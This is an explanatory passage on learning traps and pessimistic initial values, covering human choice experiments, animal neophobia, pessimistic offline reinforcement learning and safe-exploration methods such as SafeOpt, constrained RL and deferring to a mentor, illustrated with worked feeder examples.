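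The update rule gives a simple explanation. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and someone believes that the neglected option wins half the time, so they value it at 0.5. In the rich setting, the estimate for the favourite settles near 0.75, so 0.5 is pessimistic and a greedy chooser has no reason to try the neglected option. In the poor setting, the favourite's estimate falls towards 0.25, so 0.5 is optimistic and the neglected option comes to look better.

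Vanlooy and colleagues tested whether this also happens with gains alone or losses alone. Participants saw 12 balls drawn from one bag and 4 from another. Both bags held three balls of a common colour for every one of a rare colour, but people tended to associate the bag they had seen more often with the common colour. They then learned which colour affected their points and made 84 draws of their own. The table shows how much more likely they thought the common colour was in the bag they had seen more often than in the other. The true difference was zero.

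| Setting | Believed difference before free choice | Believed difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gains on 75% of draws | 10 points | 4 points (not significant) |
| Gains on 25% of draws | 13 points | 2 points (not significant) |
| Losses on 25% of draws | 9 points | 7 points |
| Losses on 75% of draws | 14 points | 1 point (not significant) |

The false belief clearly lasted only where losses were rare. The final difference between the two loss settings was small, about 0.27 standard deviations. People's choices showed the pattern less clearly. Overall, they chose the supposedly better bag 60% of the time where losses were rare and 54% where losses were common, but by the last draws the two groups no longer differed reliably.

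It isn't clear why the belief faded with gains. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that the contrast between winning a few points and winning nothing may have been too weak to make people stick with a favourite. Alternatively, people may credit their own choice for avoiding a loss. Each safe draw from the favourite bag would then seem to confirm that the other bag was dangerous. The researchers ran the experiments with gains (300 people) and losses (301 people) separately, so comparing them directly is risky.

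Because the bags were also identical, a false belief did no harm and people had little reason to correct it. The belief came from misread samples, so it was not an initial value in the strict sense. The results still support the more general point that a low estimate lasts longer when the learner is doing well without testing it.

### Slow to change even with full information

Missing feedback is not the whole explanation, because people often don't adapt quickly even when they can see the outcome of the option they didn't choose. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) found this in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, where 525 people each made 100 choices between a safe option that always gave 250 points and a risky one that gave either 500 or nothing. In one version, the chance of 500 rose steadily from 1% to 100%, so the risky option became the better choice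 halfway through. In another, the chance fell from 100%, and the safe option became the better choice. Some people saw only the outcome of the option they chose, while others saw both outcomes.

| Share of best choices in the second half | Risky option improved | Risky option got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the chosen outcome | 44% | 67% |
| Saw both outcomes | 52% | 64% |

Seeing both outcomes reduced the gap from 23 percentage points to 12. The hot stove effect can explain why people who saw only the outcomes of their own choices missed the improvement, but it can't explain the gap that remained. Even when they saw both outcomes, people facing an improving option took more than 75 choices to start making the best choice more than half the time. By then, the risky option was paying out about three times in four.

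A general preference for certainty may explain much of the remaining gap. In a third version, the chance of 500 stayed at 50%, so both options had the same average payoff. People who saw both outcomes picked the risky option only 44% of the time, and those who saw only the outcome of their own choice picked it 38% of the time. Such a preference makes people choose worse when the risky option is better and better when the safe one is. If it simply added to or subtracted from their performance, it would produce gaps of about 12 and 24 points, very close to the observed gaps. This calculation is rough because preferences may have changed over the game, but it suggests that people may have noticed the improvement and still preferred the sure payment.

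Konstantinidis and colleagues put more weight on memory. They fitted several learning models, including the standard update rule, to each person's choices. With full feedback, the typical learning rate was 0.06 when the risky option improved and 0.12 when it got worse. An estimate lags about 16 choices behind a steady change at a rate of 0.06, and about 7 at 0.12. But the researchers had assigned people to the versions at random, so the groups should have had similar memories at the start. The fitted rates therefore describe the slower adaptation but don't explain it. Within each version, people who relied more on recent outcomes adapted better, whether the risky option was improving or getting worse.

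This experiment shows that avoidance alone is weak evidence of a learning trap, because people may keep avoiding an improved option even when they can see what it pays. It is not direct evidence against the claim that an untested initial value can last, because people's caution in the experiment came from early samples. That caution was correct at first, since the risky option was worse for the first half of the game.

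## When is a pessimistic initial value the better choice?

A pessimistic initial value is the better choice when a first try could do serious harm and the learner would have few later chances to benefit from what it learned, or when the learner can't try anything at all. In the earlier examples of mistaken caution, a bad outcome meant losing a few seeds, and the bird lived to make up the loss.

Suppose a cat may be hiding near the new feeder. A first visit does harm L with probability p. Otherwise, the bird learns that the feeder is safe, and it gains g more there than at the old feeder on each of N later visits. Trying the new feeder pays on average if

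(1 − p)gN > pL

If p is 0.05, g is 1 seed and L is equivalent to 1,000 seeds, the expected harm is 50 seeds and the expected gain is 0.95 seeds per later visit. The bird needs at least 53 later visits for the expected gain to exceed the expected harm. If only one safe feeder in ten is better than the old one, and the bird ignores the rest, it needs at least 527 visits.

With 40 later visits to each feeder, the bird should avoid new feeders, even though 95 of every 100 are safe. If it tried 100 of them, it would gain 95 × 40 = 3,800 seeds and lose 5 × 1,000 = 5,000, so avoiding them all leaves it 1,200 seeds better off. The bird has to set its initial value before it can tell the safe feeders from the dangerous ones, so a pessimistic value can be the better choice even when it is too low for most feeders.

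The number of later visits matters as much as the danger. A single visit is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −49 seeds on average. A greedy bird that starts with this accurate average never tries the feeder, even if it has 1,000 later visits and would gain 900 seeds on average by trying. To choose correctly, it needs an initial value that includes the benefit of using what it learns on later visits.

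The Fields Institute's *Exploration-exploitation models and the evolution of animal signals*, the abstract of a talk, illustrates this with a visitor to Ottawa who can try a new restaurant every night or keep returning to the first satisfactory one. The talk applied the same reasoning to animals, where it could explain why the young usually approach new objects more readily than their elders, and why predators attack more of an unfamiliar, bad-tasting prey before rejecting it if it is common. Young animals and predators of common prey both have more chances to use what they learn.

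### When the harm is death

Death also costs the bird all its later visits, so the loss grows with N. If the bird's life between one visit and the next is worth v, then L is vN. N cancels out, and the condition becomes

(1 − p)g > pv

A long future is no longer a reason to try the new feeder. The gain g is only the improvement over the old feeder, whereas v includes everything else the bird would get from being alive, so v is usually much larger. The table gives the break-even points for a gain of 1 per visit.

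| Chance of harm | Later visits needed if the harm costs 1,000 | If the harm is death, trying pays only if v is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 99 |
| 5% | 53 | 19 |
| 20% | 251 | 4 |
| 50% | 1,001 | 1 |

On this simple account, youth should make an animal bolder towards things that might hurt it, but not towards things that might kill it.

The calculation assumes that one safe visit shows the new feeder is safe. If every visit carries the same risk, a long future favors the old feeder. Suppose the old feeder gives 4 seeds per visit and the new one 6, but each trip to the new one has a 5% chance of killing the bird before it eats. If the bird must stick to one feeder, the new one yields an average of 61 seeds over 15 visits, compared with 60 from the old one. Over 50 visits, the new one yields an average of only 105 seeds, compared with 200.

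### Danger that does not depend on the choice

Danger alone is not a reason for low initial values. Leimar and colleagues simulated foragers that lived among predators, and these foragers still evolved high initial values. Exploring distracted them from watching for predators, but all feeding options were equally dangerous.

Unpredictable rewards roughly halved the initial value that evolved, while predation made little difference. When exploring raised the risk of predation, the initial value evolved to 11.80 if rewards were predictable and 5.73 if they varied a lot. When exploring had no effect on the risk, it evolved to 12.74 and 5.14. The foragers limited the danger by exploring quickly, and one example animal settled on a single option after 14 trials. An animal that explored all the time would have had a 62% chance of surviving 1,000 trials, compared with 85% for one that was always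 fully vigilant. In the main case, the evolved foragers survived about 84% of the time.

Berger-Tal and Avgar (2012), in *The Glass is Half-Full*, also found an advantage for optimism. In their foraging model, animals that could remember the location and quality of food patches did better if they overestimated a new environment than if they judged it accurately. This fits the break-even calculation, because an animal with a memory can use one discovery many times.

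### Waiting before approaching

An animal can sometimes reduce the danger of approaching an unfamiliar object by watching it first. *The optimal time to approach an unfamiliar object* (Sherratt, Dewan and Skelhorn, 2023) models an observer that becomes less worried the longer it watches an object without being attacked. It approaches once the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss.

Suppose a bird thinks there is a 20% chance that an object hides a predator, and that a hidden predator would have a 10% chance of attacking in any given minute. After 15 quiet minutes, the chance of a predator is just under 5%. If the bird had started at 50%, it would have needed 28 minutes to reach the same level. A more pessimistic bird therefore still approaches, but later. Waiting helps only with dangers that can be detected from a distance, so it wouldn't help a bird learn whether a berry is poisonous.

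Sherratt and colleagues fitted their model to published data on chicks that attacked artificial caterpillars with no, one or two snake-like features. The best waiting time depended on how dangerous the observer expected the object to be. How quickly the observer got used to the object also depended on how certain it was.

In the model that Shen and Dayan fitted to the 26 mice, how certain an animal is of its starting belief also matters. A brave mouse's expectation of danger fell almost to zero after ten visits, while a timid mouse's barely changed. The timid mouse started with a higher expectation and was more certain of it. A cautious starting belief therefore does less harm if the animal is less certain of it, since a few safe encounters are then enough to change it.

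### Does caution track danger in animals?

If caution protects animals from danger, those that live with more danger should be more neophobic. Experiments within species support this. *Living in a risky world* describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues exposed fish and amphibian larvae to chemicals from injured members of their own species, several times a day for four days. The animals then showed a fright response to any new chemical cue, while animals in low-risk conditions did not. The chemicals signalled danger without identifying a predator, so the animals seem to have lowered their initial values for unfamiliar smells in general. *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* (Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in another species.

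This caution may help animals survive, because many don't recognise their predators from birth and can learn to only if they survive the first encounter, when they have only an initial value to guide them. *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators* reports that tadpoles exposed to risk as embryos survived better when they later faced predators. However, exposure to risk can also make animals more watchful or less active, so better survival is not clear evidence for neophobia in particular. The paper also notes that such defences may do more harm than good where the risk is low.

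Uncertainty about the danger also matters. In *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023) studied two wild guppy populations, both in places with many predators. The fish's neophobia varied with water speed, pool width and habitat complexity. The researchers had expected this because these conditions affect how much information about danger reaches the fish.

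Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, propose that no stimulus seems completely new to an animal. They describe fear of novelty as inborn fears plus fears generalised from similar past experiences, minus whatever the animal has learned is harmless. Broad inborn fears make sense for an animal with no experience, because being wary of everything long and slithering is safer than fearing a single venomous species. Their model also provides another possible explanation for Brown and colleagues' results, which is that the larvae may have generalised from one frightening smell to others, much as BeanFest players judged new beans by their resemblance to bad ones.

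Comparisons between species give weaker support. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues tested 1,439 birds from 136 species through the ManyBirds Project (*A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, 2025). They timed how long each bird took to touch familiar food, with and without a new, brightly coloured object beside it, and measured neophobia as the extra delay when the object was there.

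After allowing for shared ancestry and other traits, they found that the extra delay was about 136 seconds shorter in resident species than in migratory ones, with a 95% interval from 6 to 275 seconds. They had predicted this difference because migrants pass through many places and have little time to learn the dangers of each. But migrants also have fewer later chances to use what they learn in any one place, so under the break-even calculation they should be more cautious even if every place were equally dangerous.

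Part of the difference may not be neophobia. Migrants took about 104 seconds longer than residents to touch the food when there was no new object. In the same analysis, the new object delayed migrants by 45 seconds more than it delayed residents, but the interval for that figure included zero.

Other results don't fit a simple link between danger and caution. Larger birds usually face fewer predators, yet body mass had no detectable effect. Large species also tend to live longer and breed more slowly, which could favour caution and cancel out the effect of fewer predators. Miller and colleagues expected birds in groups to be bolder, since a predator is less likely to catch any particular one, but in three of their four analyses they were more cautious. One possible reason is that each bird waits for another to go first, so that it can learn from the attempt without taking the risk itself.

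Diet had a clearer effect than migration. For each additional type of food in a species' diet, the extra delay was about 62 seconds shorter. Miller and colleagues suggest that neophobia may keep some species from developing a broader diet. If so, caution would affect how a species lives as well as reflect it.

Miller and colleagues did not measure predation, and 90% of their birds lived in laboratories or zoos. The evidence that caution increases with danger therefore comes mainly from experiments that directly changed how dangerous the environment seemed. In those experiments, animals became more cautious within a few days.

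### Learning from a fixed record

Offline learning gives a different reason for pessimism, because the learner can't correct an overestimate by trying the action. For example, a hospital might want to learn which treatments to use from past patients' records, without experimenting on new patients. If the learner overestimates a treatment's value, it may recommend that treatment because of the error.

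Rarely tried actions cause the most trouble because their average rewards are noisier. Suppose a record contains one action worth 1 that appears 100 times and 20 actions worth 0 that appear once each, and every reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. About 97% of the time, at least one worthless action will have a higher average reward than the good one, and a greedy learner will pick a worthless action.

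Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem spurious correlation. The errors in the data influence which action the learner chooses, so the chosen action is likely to be one that the data overrate. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

pessimistic estimate = estimate from the record − Γ

The penalty Γ is specific to each state, action and step, and must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its penalty. It has the same form as an exploration bonus, with the sign reversed. In the example, a penalty of 3/√N, where N is the number of times the action appears, lowers the good action's estimate from about 1 to 0.7. A worthless action would then need a reward of more than 3.7 on its only try to look better, and the chance that any of the 20 worthless actions gets one is about 0.2%.

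For a single choice, the guarantee takes three steps, assuming that no estimate is off by more than its penalty:

- The chosen action's true value is at least its pessimistic estimate.
- That estimate is at least as high as the best action's pessimistic estimate, or the learner would have chosen the best action instead.
- The best action's pessimistic estimate is at most 2Γ below its true value, because the error and the penalty can each lower it by Γ.

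The learner therefore loses at most twice the penalty for the best action. This bound doesn't depend on the penalties for the other actions, so it holds however poorly the record covers them.

In tasks with several steps, the method of Jin, Yang and Wang works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates every action's value, subtracts the penalty, and limits the result to between 0 and the most a learner could still earn. It then chooses the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's value when estimating the step before. They prove that the total loss is at most twice the average total penalty along the best policy's route. Only coverage of that route matters, whereas earlier theory usually assumed that the record covered all states and actions well enough. If the record covers that route well, the limit on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where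 K is the number of recorded attempts, so four times as many attempts halve it.

They also prove that, when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, no offline method can do much better in the worst case. The possible improvement depends on the number of features and steps. If the record contains no information about the best route, no method can reliably find it.

The simplest version of their formula gives every state-action pair its own feature. The estimate is the sum of the recorded outcomes divided by N + 1, and the penalty is β/√(N + 1), where the constant β depends on the size of the task and the confidence required. This is the rule that counts an initial value as one extra observation, with that value set to 0. Because rewards in this setting are never negative, 0 is the lowest possible value. A pair that never appears in the record keeps that value, and the penalty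 lowers the estimates for pairs that appear only a few times.

Pessimism makes little difference if the record covers everything evenly. In a single choice between actions that appear equally often, every action has the same penalty, so the ranking does not change. Where coverage is uneven, pessimism can make the learner miss a good action. Suppose a bird has a record of 100 visits to an old feeder, which always gives 4 seeds, and one visit to a new feeder, which gives 12 seeds half the time and nothing otherwise. The one visit to the new feeder yielded 12. If the bird subtracts a penalty of 12/√N from each feeder's average, where N is the number of recorded visits to that feeder, its estimates are 2.8 for the old feeder and 0 for the new one. The bird chooses the old feeder and loses an average of 2 seeds per visit. If the record showed the new feeder's true average of 6, the bird would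 need at least 15 recorded visits to the new feeder to prefer it.

The theorem also holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the errors. Jin, Yang and Wang provide such a penalty for the linear tasks, but one is harder to construct for neural networks. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that common measures of a network's uncertainty can be too low in the gaps between data. A penalty based on them could therefore be too small where the learner most needs it. Sun and colleagues avoid measuring uncertainty by adding a constant to every reward, but their method has no comparable guarantee.

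### When the learner can gather data again

The best values for an offline learner can become a learning trap once it can act. Suppose the bird can now visit both feeders but keeps its pessimistic estimates of 2.8 for the old one and 0 for the new one. It chooses the old feeder. Each visit shrinks the penalty on that feeder, so its estimate rises towards 4, further above the new feeder's estimate, which stays at 0.

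Random choices would get the bird out of the trap only slowly. If it made one choice in ten at random and used the ordinary update rule with a learning rate of 0.1, it would need about 220 choices to start preferring the new feeder, even if every visit there yielded the average of 6 seeds.

The bird can avoid this if it has stored the averages and visit counts separately from the penalties. Adding 12/√N instead of subtracting it gives 5.2 for the old feeder and 24 for the new one, so the bird tries the new feeder at once. It can't do this if it has stored only the pessimistic estimates, because an estimate of 0 could belong to a feeder that was empty on 100 visits or to one it has never visited, and only the second is worth exploring.

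Even when a learner can act, replacing the penalty with a bonus is not always justified. Jin, Yang and Wang study offline learning partly because gathering data can be costly and risky in fields such as medicine and driving, and the risk remains when a learner moves from records to real patients or roads. The break-even calculation should therefore be done separately for each untried action. A learner can add a bonus to actions whose worst outcome is a small loss and keep the penalty on those that could kill someone.

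The calculation also assumes that the harm and the gain fall on the same individual. A bird that risks visiting a new feeder gets the later seeds itself. In a hospital, the first patient to receive an untested treatment bears the risk, but most of the N later benefits go to other people. When N is large, the trial can be worthwhile on average and still be unacceptable to that patient.

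## How can a cautious learner be kept open to correction?

A cautious learner can correct a low estimate only if it gets evidence about the option it avoids. It can try the option again, watch others, test similar options first, or ask someone who knows more. The best choice depends largely on how much harm one bad try could do.

| Remedy | Source of the evidence | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
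| Retry neglected actions | The learner's own tries | Lost reward on poor options | One try can be fatal |
| Explore optimistically, then act cautiously | The learner's own tries during training | Accidents during training | Those accidents do real harm |
| Copy others | Tries prompted by other learners' choices | Some bad choices copied too | Nearly everyone avoids the option |
| Test similar options first | Neighbours of options known to be safe | Slow progress | Danger surrounds the good option |
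| Ask a mentor | What the mentor does | The mentor's time | The mentor avoids the option too |

### Retrying neglected actions

In incremental Q-learning, the second algorithm of Even-Dar and Mansour, the learner adds a promotion to each action's estimate and takes the action with the highest total. An action's promotion grows each time the learner is in that state and takes a different action, and returns to zero when the learner takes the action. The count-based bonuses described earlier don't grow back.

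The amount added for each skipped visit shrinks as the learner gains experience of the action, for example to 1/(n + 1) seeds after n tries. The bird's estimate for the new feeder again starts at 2 seeds. The new feeder gives 6, the old one gives 4, and the learning rate is 0.1. The bird has used the old feeder so often that the old feeder's promotion is negligible. Over three visits to the old feeder, the new one's total rises from 2 to 5, so the bird tries it on the fourth choice. This raises the estimate to 2.4 and resets the promotion. The bird then makes four more visits to the old feeder before it tries the new one again. After seven tries, the estimate is 4.09, which exceeds the old feeder's 4 without a promotion. The bird reaches this point in 30 choices, compared with about 140 for an epsilon-greedy bird with ε at 0.1.

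If the new feeder really gave only 2 seeds, the bird would keep checking it, but less and less often. In 10,000 choices it would try the feeder about 100 times and lose 200 seeds. The epsilon-greedy bird would try it about 500 times and lose 1,000.

Even-Dar and Mansour prove by contradiction that the learner retries every action forever. If it stopped taking an action in a state that it kept visiting, that action's promotion would grow without limit while the promotions of the actions it did take kept returning to zero, so the neglected action would eventually have the highest total. The estimates therefore converge to the true values, wherever they started, and a bad first result can't exclude an action permanently. In a test on a random task with 50 states, the method performed much like epsilon-greedy choice with a declining ε. How quickly the learner retries an action also depends on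 the scale of the rewards. If feeders held thousands of seeds, a promotion of one seed per visit could take thousands of visits to have any effect.

Like their proof for optimistic initial values, this one assumes that the learner can always reach every state again, so it doesn't cover a learner that can die. If each visit to the new feeder carries a 5% risk of a fatal attack, a bird that keeps retrying it has a 36% chance of surviving 20 tries and a 0.6% chance of surviving 100. A very low initial value only delays the danger. At −1,000 seeds, the bird first tries the new feeder after 1,005 visits to the old one. If a try can be fatal, the learner should use the previous section's break-even calculation to decide whether to try even once.

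### Exploring optimistically while learning to be cautious

If accidents during training are acceptable, as in a simulator, a learner can explore boldly and still end up with cautious behaviour. In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner maximises reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. A risk-averse version applies the limit to the average cost of the worst attempts, for instance the worst 5%. Such a learner can keep avoiding a route it has hardly tried because it overestimates the route's cost.

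McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called ORAC. It trains several networks to estimate reward and several to estimate cost, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. While exploring, it uses

optimistic reward = average estimate + b × disagreement

optimistic cost = average estimate − c × disagreement

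where b and c set the amount of optimism. Suppose two networks put the cost of a route at 5 and 9, so the average is 7 and the disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, is 2. With c at 2, the optimistic cost is 3. If the limit is 5, the route now looks acceptable. ORAC uses these figures only to nudge its actions during training, and the policy it is learning remains risk-averse.

The clearest test is a maze with two routes to a goal and a cost limit of 5. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long route always costs 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route costs 4.7 on average but far exceeds the limit in the worst 5% of attempts, so a risk-averse learner should take the long route. ORAC learned to take it in all ten runs, while WCSAC, the risk-averse method it builds on, did so in six. With a 10% chance of a guard, ORAC succeeded in eight runs and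 WCSAC in three. In its failed runs, WCSAC took neither route. The researchers gave both methods some help by placing a small extra reward along the long route.

The gains were smaller in more complex simulations. The table gives averages over ten runs, with WCSAC's figure first. The worst-case cost is the average cost of the worst attempts, and the first column shows the share of attempts included.

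| Task and share of worst attempts | Cost limit | Reward (WCSAC, ORAC) | Worst-case cost (WCSAC, ORAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, worst half | 10 | 33.8, 34.2 | 8.7, 8.9 |
| Reach a goal, worst quarter | 10 | 32.1, 32.8 | 10.6, 10.0 |
| Press a button, worst half | 10 | 14.2, 13.9 | 11.9, 9.6 |
| Press a button, worst quarter | 10 | 10.1, 11.2 | 11.4, 12.7 |
| Manage a building's energy, worst 5% | 720 | −1,418, −1,299 | 700, 703 |

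Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the fourth row, both methods exceeded the limit, ORAC by more. The maze is good evidence that optimism can free a risk-averse learner from a trap, but the other tasks show only a modest benefit. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safety during training.

### Copying others

A learner that avoids an option may live among others that still use it. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, by Wataru Toyokawa and Wolfgang Gaissmaier, examines whether copying them can undo the hot stove effect. In the basic simulation, a safe option always pays 1 and a risky one pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Ten learners can see what the others choose but not what they earn. Each one's chance of choosing the risky option is

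(1 − σ) × own chance + σ × R^θ / (R^θ + S^θ)

where R and S are the numbers of learners that last chose the risky and the safe option. The copying weight σ sets how much the learner relies on others. The conformity exponent θ sets how strongly it favours the majority.

Suppose eight birds used a reliable feeder last time and two used a variable one that is better on average. After some bad luck, one bird's own chance of choosing the variable feeder has dropped to 2%. If σ is 0.25 and θ is 1, copying raises that chance to 6.5%, even though most of the flock used the reliable feeder. The flock is less biased against the variable feeder than this bird is, so copying makes the bird explore more. If θ is 4, the bird gives the majority much more weight, so copying lowers the chance to 1.6% and strengthens the bias.

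When learners copy each other moderately, those disappointed by the risky option return to it often enough to discover that it pays well. Fewer learners then choose the safe option, so copying draws fewer others to it. Once most of the group prefers the risky option, conformity helps to maintain that preference. In a simplified model of a whole population, however, strong conformity combined with a high copying weight can keep the group on whichever option was more popular at the start. Learners that rely almost entirely on copying also learn little for themselves.

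Toyokawa and Gaissmaier tested the idea online with 585 people, 185 playing alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. The risky option was better than the safe one in three tasks and worse in a fourth. On average, people gave others' choices a weight of only 8% to 12%, and θ was between 1.4 and 1.8. People who gave others' choices more weight chose the risky option more often in all four tasks, including the one where it was worse. Copying seems to push people towards risk whether or not the risk is worth taking. The researchers argue that this does little harm overall, because riskier options often pay more. Groups as a whole did not switch to the risky option, which the researchers attribute partly to how little people copied. The link between copying and risk-taking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers estimated the copying weights from largely the same choices.

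Copying is better suited to correcting avoidance caused by bad luck than avoidance caused by a shared low initial value. In the simulations, both options start at 0 and the learners come to differ through luck, so some of them usually still favour the risky option and the others can copy them. If a whole flock avoids a feeder because every bird started with the same low value for it, there is no bird at the feeder to copy.

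### Testing similar options first

A learner can approach an unfamiliar option through a series of similar ones, as long as similar options are about equally dangerous. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into a method called SafeOpt. It needs at least one option known to be safe and a limit on how sharply the outcome can change from one option to the next. An untested option x′ counts as safe if some tested option x satisfies

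lower bound for x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h

where L is the largest possible change per unit of distance and h is the worst acceptable outcome.

Suppose the feeders along a hedge have safety scores that change by at most 1 per metre, and a score below 0 is unacceptable. If a bird knows that one feeder scores at least 5, every feeder within 5 metres must score at least 0. The bird can then test a feeder 4 metres along. If that one scores at least 3, the known safe stretch extends to 7 metres from the first feeder in that direction. A mouse that approaches a new object in short, cautious visits may learn what is safe in a similar way.

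SafeOpt is pessimistic about which options it may try but optimistic about which are worth testing. Among the options it counts as safe, it considers those that might be the best and those that could let it count more options as safe if they turned out as well as the evidence allows. It then tests the one it is least certain about. The second group matters because it can include poor options that lead to better ones. In simulations, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always took the most promising safe option. The simpler method sometimes ignored poor options at the edge of the safe set and so never reached better ones beyond them.

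Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and finds an option close to the best it can safely reach. In a test on recorded film ratings, where a below-average rating counted as unsafe, it very rarely made an unsafe recommendation. For one user, it started from *Return of the Jedi*, and its first four recommendations were all acceptable. The fourth recommendation from a method without the safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt had similar results on recordings of rats' muscle responses to spinal stimulation.

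The guarantee fails if outcomes can change more sharply than the designer assumed. Even with correct assumptions, SafeOpt can't cross a dangerous gap. If the scores along the hedge fall below 0 for a few metres, the bird will never reach an excellent, safe feeder on the other side. Someone else may have to provide the experience, as researchers did when they put an object in some mice's home cages before the test.

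In tasks with several steps, a learner can enter a safe state that it can't safely leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore also requires that the learner be able to reach a new state safely and return from it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends these conditions to actions with random results. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) acknowledges that safe exploration still can't discover safe behaviour that is cut off from what the learner already knows to be safe.

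Another approach is to start with a complete way of behaving that is safe but mediocre. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SOOPER. Before each action, the learner adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then returning to the safe behaviour. If the cost limit is 10, the learner has accumulated 4 and the estimate is 5, it may take the action. If the estimate is 7, it switches to the safe behaviour for that step. It also plans with an extra reward for uncertain situations, so it keeps learning in the places it is allowed to go.

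Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it earned about twice the reward of the original safe behaviour and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Their proof requires a safe starting behaviour, a reliable measure of uncertainty and a reset after each attempt. The proof covers only the average total cost, so individual accidents are still possible.

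### Asking a mentor

A mentor can supply evidence about options that the learner considers too dangerous to try. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, a number below 1. It then chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case value across the models in that set.

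Suppose a bird has two models. In the first, which it thinks is 70% likely, the new feeder is safe and worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, a cat often hides there and the feeder is worth only 0.1. The old feeder is worth 0.4 in both. If β is 0.8, the bird has to consider both models, so the new feeder's worst case is 0.1 and the bird stays with the old one.

To decide whether to defer, the learner randomly picks a model of the world and a guess about the mentor's behaviour, according to their probabilities. It defers, letting the mentor act, if the mentor's value in that model exceeds the learner's own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if that worst-case value is 0. If the bird is sure that the mentor would use the new feeder, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the bird defers 7% of the time. Suppose a cat would show itself on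 half of all visits. One quiet visit by the mentor then raises the probability of the first model to 82%, which is above β, so the bird drops the second model and starts using the new feeder itself. With β at 0.99, it would need six quiet visits.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's would be from the same point, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. The probability that the learner ever causes a particular event of this kind for the first time, without the mentor, is at most

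(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model. The proof imagines a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives no reward forever. The constant c is the initial probability of this second model divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, β has to be 0.99995 to keep the risk below 5%.

The proof works for the same reason that learning traps last. No observation can distinguish the two models until the event happens. If β is high enough, the learner keeps considering the disastrous model, in which causing the event is worth 0, so it chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The same caution means that a very pessimistic learner will probably also avoid new things that would be good, unless the mentor does them first.

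These results require the learner's models to include the true model of the world, and its guesses about the mentor to include the mentor's true behaviour. The rewards it actually receives must also stay above some positive minimum. The safety result covers only events that the learner's models are complex enough to detect, and it does not rule out a disaster caused by the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long learning takes, and the calculations are impractical except with very simple sets of models.

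*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a guarantee can ignore damage already done if it compares the learner with the mentor from the learner's current position. A learner that has ruined its prospects can count as successful because the mentor could do no better from there. The paper's own guarantee compares the two from the learner's original starting point, even when some mistakes are permanent. The learner asks for help when the mentor has not shown it the action it is considering in a similar enough situation. This works only if an action that is safe in one situation is about as safe in similar ones.

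Plaut and colleagues prove that both the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help fall towards zero, but the share of requests can fall very slowly. Their upper bound on the number of requests grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, that is about 3% of the first million steps with one measurement, but more than half of them with ten. The learner also aims only to do about as well as the mentor, so it can learn to avoid a good option if the mentor wrongly avoids it.
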